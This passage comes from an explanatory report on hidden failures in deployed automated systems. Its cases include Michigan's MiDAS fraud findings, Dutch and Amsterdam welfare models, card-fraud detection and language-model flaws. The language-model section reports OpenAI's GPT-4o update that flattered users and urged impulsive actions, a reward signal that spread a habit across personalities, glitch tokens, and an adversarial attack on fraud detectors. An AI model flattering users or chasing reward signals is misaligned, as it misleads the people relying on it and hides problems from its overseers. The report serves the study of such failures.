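Many of the mismatches came from the agency's own methods. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off at the start of February. According to a lawsuit, the agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and treated him as having earned $723.62 each week, including the weeks when he had no job. When an employer and a worker gave different reasons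 for why a job ended, the system treated the employer's as correct.

MiDAS also lacked some of the evidence. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that some data disappeared or became corrupted during the move from the mainframe (republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*). Faxed forms went into a separate archive that MiDAS couldn't read. A claimant could therefore send the agency proof of innocence and still receive a fraud finding.

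The rules treated people who did not answer the questionnaire as guilty, even though many never saw it. It appeared in an online account that they had little reason to open once their benefits ended, and letters often went to old addresses because MiDAS searched records going back six years.

A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, had encouraged some of this. It recommended spreading earnings across the quarter when neither side supplied better figures, and urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. But CSG also wanted an examiner to review the software's recommended decisions and the questionnaire to explain the accusation clearly. The agency's new questionnaire left out the explanation and, unlike the old one, didn't warn people that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

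### What officials counted as success

The agency judged MiDAS by the number of fraud cases and the money they brought in. *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* (Kruth, 2015) reported that the agency established over 26,000 cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average. The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* (2016) gives a similar count but puts it at about double the 2012 figure, so the longer-term average was probably well below the 2012 level. The state's fund of penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

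Each false accusation added to the case count, and revenue also rose whenever the state collected money from someone it had falsely accused. Most of the system's apparent success came from these errors, and a less accurate detector would have looked better on both measures.

The agency had reason to expect more cases than before, because the state's auditor had earlier found that it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Still, a fivefold rise should have prompted someone to check a few hundred cases. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) cites a legislative analysis that attributed only 0.7% of Michigan's unemployment payments in 2009 to fraud. When fraud is that rare, even a fairly accurate detector will flag many honest people.

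### Lawyers, judges and auditors

Judges who heard appeals saw the problem within seven months. On 29 April 2014, one of them threw out a fraud finding and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", after the agency's representative conceded that the claimant had committed no fraud. Other judges reached similar decisions that summer. In its May and September 2014 reports to the agency, CSG also mentioned trouble with the converted data but mostly praised the system's efficiency.

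Lawyers who represented the unemployed noticed a surge in calls. Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic at the University of Michigan, and a colleague wrote to the US Department of Labor. The Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal charity, joined several claimants in a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and press reports followed that summer. In Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015), Gray estimated that more than 90% of the people accused were innocent. His clients were not a random sample, but his estimate was close to what the agency later found for cases decided by computer.

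In August 2015 the agency stopped issuing fraud findings without staff review and pulled back about 8,500 cases awaiting a judge. By late September staff had re-examined 7,328 of them and confirmed fraud in 582, or 8%, according to FOX 17 (2015). This was the first sound public evidence of how often the findings were wrong, so the discovery time was about 23 months, although someone inside the agency had known of at least one failure since April 2014.

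The state's Auditor General published an audit the following February. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions. The appeals record was the agency's closest thing to an accuracy check during those two years. Until the agency reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed, an official could reasonably have argued that the 8% didn't show how accurate the other findings were, because people who appeal are more likely to be innocent than those who don't.

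Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* quotes the vendor as saying that MiDAS ran for so long because it was working as the state intended, and that officials asked about turning it off only once newspapers had made it a big enough issue.

### Why the published error rates differ

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed its findings in several batches, and the figures in circulation come from different batches. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts for the earliest review. The other figures come from two of the agency's announcements, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

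| Review | Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | Software alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | Software and staff | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Software alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Software and staff | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| August 2017, final | All cases | 62,784 | about 44,000 | 70% |

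The 93% and 85% reversal rates are compatible. If the 22,427 cases in the first review were among the 40,195 in the last, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the other 17,768. The first batch may have contained weaker cases. Kohl applies the 93% rate to all of the more than 60,000 findings, but the correct rate for them is 70%.

A reversed finding does not always mean the person was entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversals the claimant had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud. One plaintiff in *Cahoo*, for example, agreed that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. But the interim announcement said that 72% of the reversals in that batch came from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed those cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers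 often didn't. Some people in that group may have been overpaid, and a few may have committed fraud that nobody could prove any longer. The 85% is therefore the share of fraud findings that could not stand, which is what matters to someone facing a fourfold penalty, but it overstates how many people owed nothing.

The lower rate for cases involving staff is weak evidence that human review helps. Staff used the same logic trees as the software, so a person who followed the rules could reach the same wrong answer. The agency also did not assign cases to staff at random, and the ones sent to an investigator may have had better evidence from the start.

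These figures describe only the cases that MiDAS flagged. They imply a positive predictive value of about 15% for the software alone and 56% where staff were involved. Nobody reviewed a comparable set of unflagged claims, so its sensitivity and overall accuracy remain unknown. The other systems followed the usual pattern of a latent failure, in which a respectable headline metric hid a weak spot, but MiDAS had no measure of correctness at all, and officials treated its output as though it were one. The agency also filled part of this gap with unverified findings, because an accusation that nobody answered became final after 30 days and went into the records as fraud.

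### Repayment and reform

Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer, and it cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%. The agency refunded about $21 million after its review. Repairing the harm took much longer than switching off the automatic findings. In March 2020, the University of Michigan's clinic told state senators that it believed the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 of the people MiDAS had charged. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants could seek damages from the state. A lower court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS launched.

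In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. It noted that the four plaintiffs still in the case had each been sent notices and given a chance to appeal before losing any money. The court was ruling on what the law clearly required of the two supervisors, and it did not find that the accusations were accurate.

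### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In the Netherlands, a tax authority model made some groups of parents much more likely than others to be investigated. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority introduced the model in 2013 to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect. Officials then checked high-scoring applications by hand. Incorrect applications were not necessarily fraudulent, but the authority treated many parents harshly over small errors and demanded large repayments.

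One input to the Dutch childcare benefit model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that this built discrimination into the design. Another input was the age of the applicant's citizen service number. This could partly stand in for nationality, since people who immigrate as adults receive their numbers later in life than people born in the country. The model could therefore still have discriminated by nationality if only the nationality field had been deleted.

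Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that the odds of being selected by the risk model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others in 2014, and 5.74 times as high in 2018. The odds are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. If the model had selected 1% of other parents in 2014, for example, it would have selected about 7.8% of parents of foreign descent.

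Unequal selection alone doesn't show how many selections were mistaken, because the groups may have differed in how often they made errors on the form, much as disease rates differed in the X-ray studies. An evaluator would need to know how often applications from each group were wrong, including the applications that nobody checked. Separately, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, held that the tax authority had no lawful basis for using nationality in the model, as it did from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The €2.75 million fine also covered other uses of nationality data.

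Outsiders exposed the practice. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half its parents, almost all of them of foreign descent, lost their benefit. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw investigated together, and the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opened an inquiry into how officials had used nationality. It published its report in 2020, about seven years after the model entered use.

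The model was only part of the scandal. For 2014, Equinet gives an odds ratio of 16.10 for selection by CAF, a team that pursued suspected organised fraud. That is almost twice the ratio for the risk model, so scrapping the software would not have removed the most unequal form of selection. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

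### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, published in June 2025, described Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer system. The city's model, called Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications for closer review. Its developers left out nationality, chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and tested it for bias before using it.

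Those tests showed that, among people who had done nothing wrong, the model flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others, and the gap largely disappeared in tests. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. Amsterdam abandoned the project later that year.

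The training data may explain part of this. They covered people whom officials had chosen to investigate in the past, whereas the pilot covered new applicants. A correction that balances the errors in one population may not balance them in another. Random variation could also have contributed, since a short pilot wrongly flags few people in each group.

Smart Check never fully became a hidden failure, because the city found the flaw during a limited trial and stopped. MiDAS produced tens of thousands of fraud findings before anyone published a comparable check.

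### Missed fraud and late answers

When a card issuer approves a fraudulent payment, it may hear nothing for weeks, whereas a wrongly accused person has a reason to complain. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) explained in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* that investigators have time to check only a small number of the most suspicious payments each day, usually by contacting the cardholder. The issuer eventually assumes that the other payments were genuine unless customers dispute them.

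The feedback is therefore selective and delayed. The issuer gets quick feedback only on payments its system flagged as suspicious, so it gets none on a new type of fraud that doesn't look suspicious.

Suppose an issuer handles a million payments a week. In an ordinary week, 1,000 are fraudulent, and the system flags 900 of them along with 600 genuine payments. Its sensitivity is 90% and its positive predictive value is 60%. Then a new type of fraud adds 500 fraudulent payments a week, and the system flags only five of them. True sensitivity falls to 905 out of 1,500, or 60%. But the positive predictive value, now 905 out of 1,505, is still 60%, and accuracy falls only from 99.93% to 99.88%.

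The issuer can also estimate sensitivity from the frauds it knows about. Suppose customers report 20% of missed frauds within a week, 60% within four weeks, and all of them eventually. The table shows what the issuer would measure for one week's payments as the reports came in.

| Time since the payments | Measured sensitivity, ordinary week | Measured sensitivity, week with the new fraud |
|---|---|---|
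| Same day | 100% | 100% |
| One week | 98% | 88% |
| Four weeks | 94% | 72% |
| All reports received | 90% | 60% |

After a week, the issuer measures a sensitivity of 88%. This would not alarm an analyst who remembers that the system normally catches 90% of fraud. The analyst would see the problem only by comparing the figure with those for other weeks, also measured after one week, which are normally 98%. Even this comparison works only if customers notice the fraud. If the new fraud consists of small charges and customers only ever report 100 of the 495 that the system missed each week, measured sensitivity will settle at about 82%, and the issuer will never learn the true figure unless it also checks some payments that looked harmless.

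Selective feedback can make the detector worse. If the issuer retrains it on recent payments and labels everything without a complaint as genuine, missed frauds become training examples of normal behaviour. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues proposed training one classifier on investigators' recent answers and another on older payments whose status had become clear, then combining their scores. On more than 75 million real transactions from three years, this worked better than pooling all the data, in which the few recent answers had little influence. The method makes better use of the answers the issuer has, but it can't identify which of the payments nobody has questioned were fraudulent.

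Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also argued for judging a detector by the share of its top alerts that are real frauds, since investigators can act on only a limited number each day. This is a sensible way to allocate their time, but in the example above, the measure stays at 60% while the new fraud goes undetected.

### Fraudsters who adapt

Fraudsters can deliberately search for new kinds of fraud that a detector misses. Someone with a supply of stolen card numbers can vary the amount, time and merchant, see which payments go through, and repeat whatever works. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) automated this in *FRAUD-RLA* with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Their attack balances trying new kinds of payment against repeating successful ones, and needs much less knowledge of the detector than earlier methods. It worked against two detection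 systems on three datasets.

These simulations don't show how many criminals work this way. Real fraudsters also risk losing a card with each failed attempt, because the issuer may block it after one suspicious payment. But the attack needs less access than the search that defeated KataGo, because a fraudster only has to see whether each payment was approved.

Label delay gives fraudsters an advantage, because they learn within seconds whether a payment went through, while the issuer may take weeks to learn that it should have stopped it. If the new frauds in the example started at 500 a week and doubled every week, there would be 7,500 in the first four weeks, and the system would have flagged about 75. By then, customers would have reported only about 60% of the missed frauds from the first week and a much smaller share of the later ones.

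### A thin public record

No bank or card company appears to have published a dated account of a fraud detector whose overall figures stayed good while it missed a new type of fraud. Companies have a reason not to publish one, since describing a gap could help other criminals exploit it. The numerical example therefore shows how such a failure can happen, but not how often.

The closest well-documented case concerns money laundering. In December 2021 a London court fined the British bank NatWest £264.8 million, after the UK's Financial Conduct Authority prosecuted it over the account of a jewellery business, Fowler Oldfield. The business had deposited about £365 million over roughly five years, about £264 million of it in cash. NatWest's automated monitoring treated some cash deposits as cheques, which carry a lower risk of money laundering, so its rules for suspicious cash did not work properly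 on them. The error affected many other customers who paid in cash through the same depots. Bank employees had reported musty-smelling notes and people behaving suspiciously at branches, but the staff who were meant to investigate took no appropriate action.

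## Do language models used by the public carry flaws of this kind?

Language models used by the public do carry such flaws, and some of the best evidence comes from their developers. Flaws that affect many conversations have usually been found within days or weeks, because hundreds of millions of people use these models and complain when the answers get worse, but flaws that depend on a rare input have lasted for years. Developers judge a language model mainly by its scores on test questions and by how often users prefer its answers. In 2025 and 2026, both measures failed to detect problems that users then reported.

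### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI said 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

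OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score their answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

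Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested the model on questions in mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because of the good A/B results, and later called this the wrong decision.

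A larger A/B test would probably not have exposed the flaw. People often like being agreed with, so the flaw could raise the model's score, much as false accusations raised the case count at Michigan's unemployment agency. OpenAI had also begun using user ratings in training, so it was training the model to please people and then approving it by the same standard.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, four days after the rollout began. The flaw, sycophancy, could appear in any conversation where someone expressed an opinion or a feeling, so a huge number of people encountered it immediately. The sudden change probably also made the flaw easier to notice, since users could compare the model with the one they had used a few days earlier. A model that had been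 equally sycophantic from the start might have drawn fewer complaints.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to block a release over issues such as deception or personality, even when the A/B tests look good. Restoring the old version reliably removed the update but did not show that the new process would catch the next similar problem.

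### Anthropic's three bugs

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

| Bug | Start | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, rising to 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
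| A faulty server setting corrupted the output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| A code change exposed an old compiler bug | 25–26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4–12 September |

The formula for the overall error rate helps explain why the routing bug was hard to detect. If the bug raised the error rate on affected requests by 20 percentage points, the overall rate would have risen by only 0.16 points at first and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. A test of a few hundred questions can't detect a rise of 0.16 points.

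Some users had a much worse experience than these averages suggest, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected at any time. Users could therefore give conflicting but accurate reports about whether Claude had become much worse.

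Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer counts a corrected error as a success, even though the user had to read through the error. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but staff did not immediately connect them to the change.

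The compiler bug is close to what Reason originally meant by a latent failure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software then picks from the most probable ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable ones, and under certain conditions it returned completely wrong results. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related fault, which unintentionally hid this one. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug had therefore existed for at least eight months, with little visible harm until the workaround was removed.

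On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, confirmed two of the bugs and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. Anthropic published the full account on 17 September. It had undone the faulty server setting about a week after it began and fixed the routing bug after a little over four weeks. It took longer to confirm the problems publicly, about two weeks for the compiler bug, three for the server setting and five for the routing bug. Users had noticed the symptoms earlier, but their complaints alone were not enough to distinguish a real fault from the normal variation in a model's answers.

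Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, developed more sensitive evaluations, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a programmer who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. His criticism seems fair for the compiler bug, because checking directly whether the code kept the most probable word could be far more sensitive than testing the model's final answers.

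### Similar failures in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another decline. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026. One lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, a deliberate trade-off that users disliked. Another added an instruction to write shorter answers. Weeks of testing had found no harm from that instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them.

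The remaining change best fits the pattern of a latent failure. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting the model's old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The deletion should have happened once, but a bug repeated it at every later step, so the model kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Programmers often pause for that long, which automated tests rarely simulate. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own staff, some of whom were using a different version of the product. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later had Claude models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it could also read the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

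ChatGPT had a strange but mostly harmless flaw. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the model's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. No evaluation score fell. The company noticed the increase that month but did not find it alarming, and looked for the cause only after another rise with GPT-5.4.

One subgroup of responses helped reveal the cause. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A reward signal for the Nerdy style had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had spread to other styles. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. But it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so the company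 added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.

Overusing the word "goblin" hurts almost nobody, but a reward signal could spread a more harmful habit in the same way. People noticed this one because the word is so odd. Slight overconfidence about drug doses, for example, would have been much harder to notice.

### Glitch tokens

Some flaws in language models lasted much longer because almost nobody typed the words that triggered them. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer builds this vocabulary in advance by repeatedly merging pairs of pieces that often appear together in a large sample of text. The model then learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, to represent each token.

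OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (mid-2020, according to Gwern) shared a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) grouped the tokens' embeddings by similarity and kept finding odd tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", near the centres of the groups. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat that token, it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 responded to similar requests with evasions, unrelated words or insults.

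They then asked that version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary. This left a few thousand candidates, which further checks with ChatGPT reduced to 374. Of these, 241 were mostly word fragments that the model completed instead of repeating, such as "bsite" for "website". The other 133 produced truly strange behaviour. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, tested GPT-J, an open model with the same basic vocabulary. GPT-J correctly repeated only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but all 100 ordinary words.

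The likely cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the models. The vocabulary sample seems to have included online shop software, game logs and Reddit threads in which a few usernames appeared constantly. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) links one token to a user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. The training text contained few or none of these strings, so training hardly adjusted their embeddings, and the models never learned how to handle them.

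The flaw was about four years old counting from GPT-2, or about two and a half counting from GPT-3. Anyone with the vocabulary list could have found it by asking a model to repeat each token, but few people had a reason to try.

By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT seemed to handle the known glitch tokens, though GPT-3 still behaved strangely in OpenAI's developer tool. That June, Willison reported that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models.

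Language models still have glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested every token in ten open models and classed an average of 14.9% as glitches. This figure isn't comparable with the 133 tokens from 2023, because they counted any token that a model failed to repeat, spell or count the letters in. Miscounting letters is a much milder fault than answering with an insult. But some of the failures affect ordinary requests. When asked about "fortawesome", an icon library for web designers, one model described a game about building forts.

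Tang and colleagues tried a simple repair, deleting the merging rules that create glitch tokens so that the tokenizer would pass the model smaller, familiar pieces instead. In one model, this fixed 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, because normal words were built from the same pieces. Removing "rastructure", for example, also broke "Infrastructure". Normal tokens are far more numerous, so the overall share of glitches rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. Their better method keeps the rules and replaces only the known glitch tokens, using the split that works best for each. Across the ten models, it fixed 85% of them without breaking any normal tokens.

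### Forecasting rare failures

A developer can't test a model on as many requests as the public will send it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to use a much smaller test to estimate the risk. Most evaluations collect one answer per prompt and record whether it was bad. A prompt that produces a bad answer once in 1,000 tries will nearly always pass. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each prompt produces the bad behaviour. For a specific bad answer, they can calculate this probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, even if the result is tiny. For a broader category, such as any useful instructions for making a poison, they have to sample hundreds of answers to each prompt.

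They then look only at the most dangerous prompts in the test. Write Q(n) for the value of p that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, predicts a straight line for many kinds of data. This is equivalent to

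−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k come from the fitted line. Every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by the same factor, so a few measured points are enough to extend the curve.

In the invented example below, a test of 1,000 prompts supplies the first two rows, and the formula gives the others.

| How rare the prompt is | Chance that it produces a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
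| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 12 |

A developer who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures. But the worst of a billion prompts would produce a bad answer about once in 12 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. But the average error in the first set of forecasts was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. The method was too optimistic in 34% of cases, compared with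 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts rather than only the most dangerous ones. It also predicted fairly well when different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

These results cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. The last row of the table extends the line a millionfold, and nobody checked a forecast over that range against real outcomes in this study. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the public's requests. That assumption fails if people find new uses for a model, or if an attacker studies its answers and uses them to adjust the next prompt.

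### A one-in-a-billion failure

Jones and colleagues wrote in 2025 that deployed language models were answering billions of queries a day. If a model answers 3 billion a day and each answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of a certain serious failure, it would fail about three times a day on average, or 1,100 times a year. The chance of at least one failure on a given day would be 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. A test with 10,000 queries would have a one-in-100,000 chance of detecting the failure, and a person who asks 20 questions a day would wait an average of 137,000 years to see it.

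So wide use guarantees that such a failure will happen, but not that anyone will identify it. If it occurs at random, each of those 1,100 people sees it once, asks again and gets a normal answer. What they report will look like isolated mistakes or misunderstandings unless the failure is spectacular or someone collects the reports.

A failure with the same average rate could instead happen every time a prompt contains a certain phrase, which appears in one query in a billion. Once someone finds the phrase, anyone can confirm the flaw in seconds, as people did with glitch tokens. An attacker can also trigger it at will.

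Forecasting works much better for random failures than for isolated triggers, because it relies on prompts that come close to causing a failure, and an isolated trigger may have none. A thousand prompts without " SolidGoldMagikarp" would reveal almost nothing about what happens when someone types it. Rumbelow and Watkins could check every token because there were only 50,257, but those tokens form about 2.5 billion two-token combinations.

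## How were the flaws found, and how long did it take?

Reliable public evidence of ChatGPT's flattery appeared within days of the update that caused it, while evidence of the flaw in mammography software took nine years. The table compares the cases in order of discovery time. It omits the chest X-ray classifiers, which were research models, and Uber's prototype and Amsterdam's Smart Check, which never got beyond trials. Here, "insider" means someone at the developer or operator or, for Autopilot, someone elsewhere in the industry.

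| Flaw | Entry into use | First known insider notice | Public evidence | Discovery time | Who found it | Did the repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24–25 April 2025 | Before release, as vague unease among testers | Late April 2025 | Days | Users and OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI restored the old version |
| Anthropic's three bugs | 5–26 August 2025 | By early September 2025 | 9–17 September 2025 | 2–5 weeks | Users and Anthropic | Yes, but different bugs followed in 2026 |
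| Waymo cars passing school buses | 20 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 or later | September–October 2025 | Under 2 months | News media, NHTSA and Waymo | No |
| Autopilot and crossing traffic | October 2015 | 2011, in an industry report | January 2017 | 15 months | NHTSA, after a death | Not established |
| False fraud findings by MiDAS | October 2013 | April 2014 | September 2015 | 23 months | Lawyers, judges, the press, then the agency | Automatic findings stopped, but redress took years |
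| KataGo and rings | 2019 | 2020 or 2021 | Late 2022 | About 3 years | Researchers with a trained attacker | No |
| Epic's sepsis alarm | 2018 | Not known | June 2021 | About 3 years | University researchers | Partly |
| Glitch tokens | 2019 (GPT-2) or 2020 (GPT-3) | Not known | Early 2023 | 2.5–4 years | Outside researchers | Only for known tokens |
| Waymo cars entering floodwater | March 2022 at the earliest | April 2026 | May 2026 | Up to 4 years | Waymo, after an empty car drove into water | No final repair when Waymo filed the recall |
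| Nationality in the Dutch benefits model | 2013 | 2013, as a deliberate input | 2020 | About 7 years | Childcare providers, journalists and the data protection authority | Not established |
| Mammography software that found no extra cancers | June 1998 | Not known | 2007 | About 9 years | University researchers | Newer products did better in one trial |
| Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre | Not known | October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | Not known | Cruise staff, then California's regulator | Never tested in driverless service |

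### What each route can establish

A discovery can show that a flaw exists, what causes it, or how often it does harm. Few of these discoveries showed all three.

Adversarial search is the best way to prove that a flaw exists, because anyone can check the failures it finds, such as by replaying the games that KataGo lost. It also measures how often an attack works, but not how often the flaw appears when nobody is trying to trigger it. It may not reveal the cause either. Four years after the ring attack, there is still only a hypothesis about why KataGo misjudges rings. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no flaw exists, as the middle rounds of KataGo's repeated training showed.

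Outside re-evaluation is better at measuring how often a system fails. Researchers who compared mammograms with cancer registries, or sepsis alerts with patients' records, could count missed cases and false alarms among ordinary patients. But a new average can hide failures in a rare subgroup as the old one did, and explaining a poor result often takes another study. Re-evaluation is also slow. The 2007 study used mammograms from 1998 to 2002, so about half of the nine years it took to discover the flaw passed after the last mammogram was taken.

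Crash investigators can often use a vehicle's data to explain a single failure second by second. But they usually start only after someone has been hurt, and they can learn very little from one crash about how often such failures happen. Cruise's crash, for example, was consistent with true rates that differed by a factor of about 200.

Complaints and lawsuits can expose a flaw when people can see that a system has harmed them. They exposed false accusations in Michigan and the Netherlands, but they would rarely expose the frauds that a detector missed. A court can force an operator to open its records, which may reveal the cause. Complaints can't show how often a system fails, because the people who complain aren't a random sample. In Michigan, the first reliable error rate came after the agency re-examined its own cases.

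An operator that monitors its own system could in principle establish all three, because it has the logs, knows how often each situation arises, and can change the software to test an explanation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly notes that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, while developers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. Outsiders could hardly have separated Anthropic's three overlapping bugs. But staff find only what they have chosen to measure, and they don't have to publish what they find. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. US law requires these filings to cover only what matters to investors, so the low figure doesn't prove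 that companies hid anything, but it does mean that outsiders can't rely on the filings to learn about failures.

### Flaws that insiders knew about

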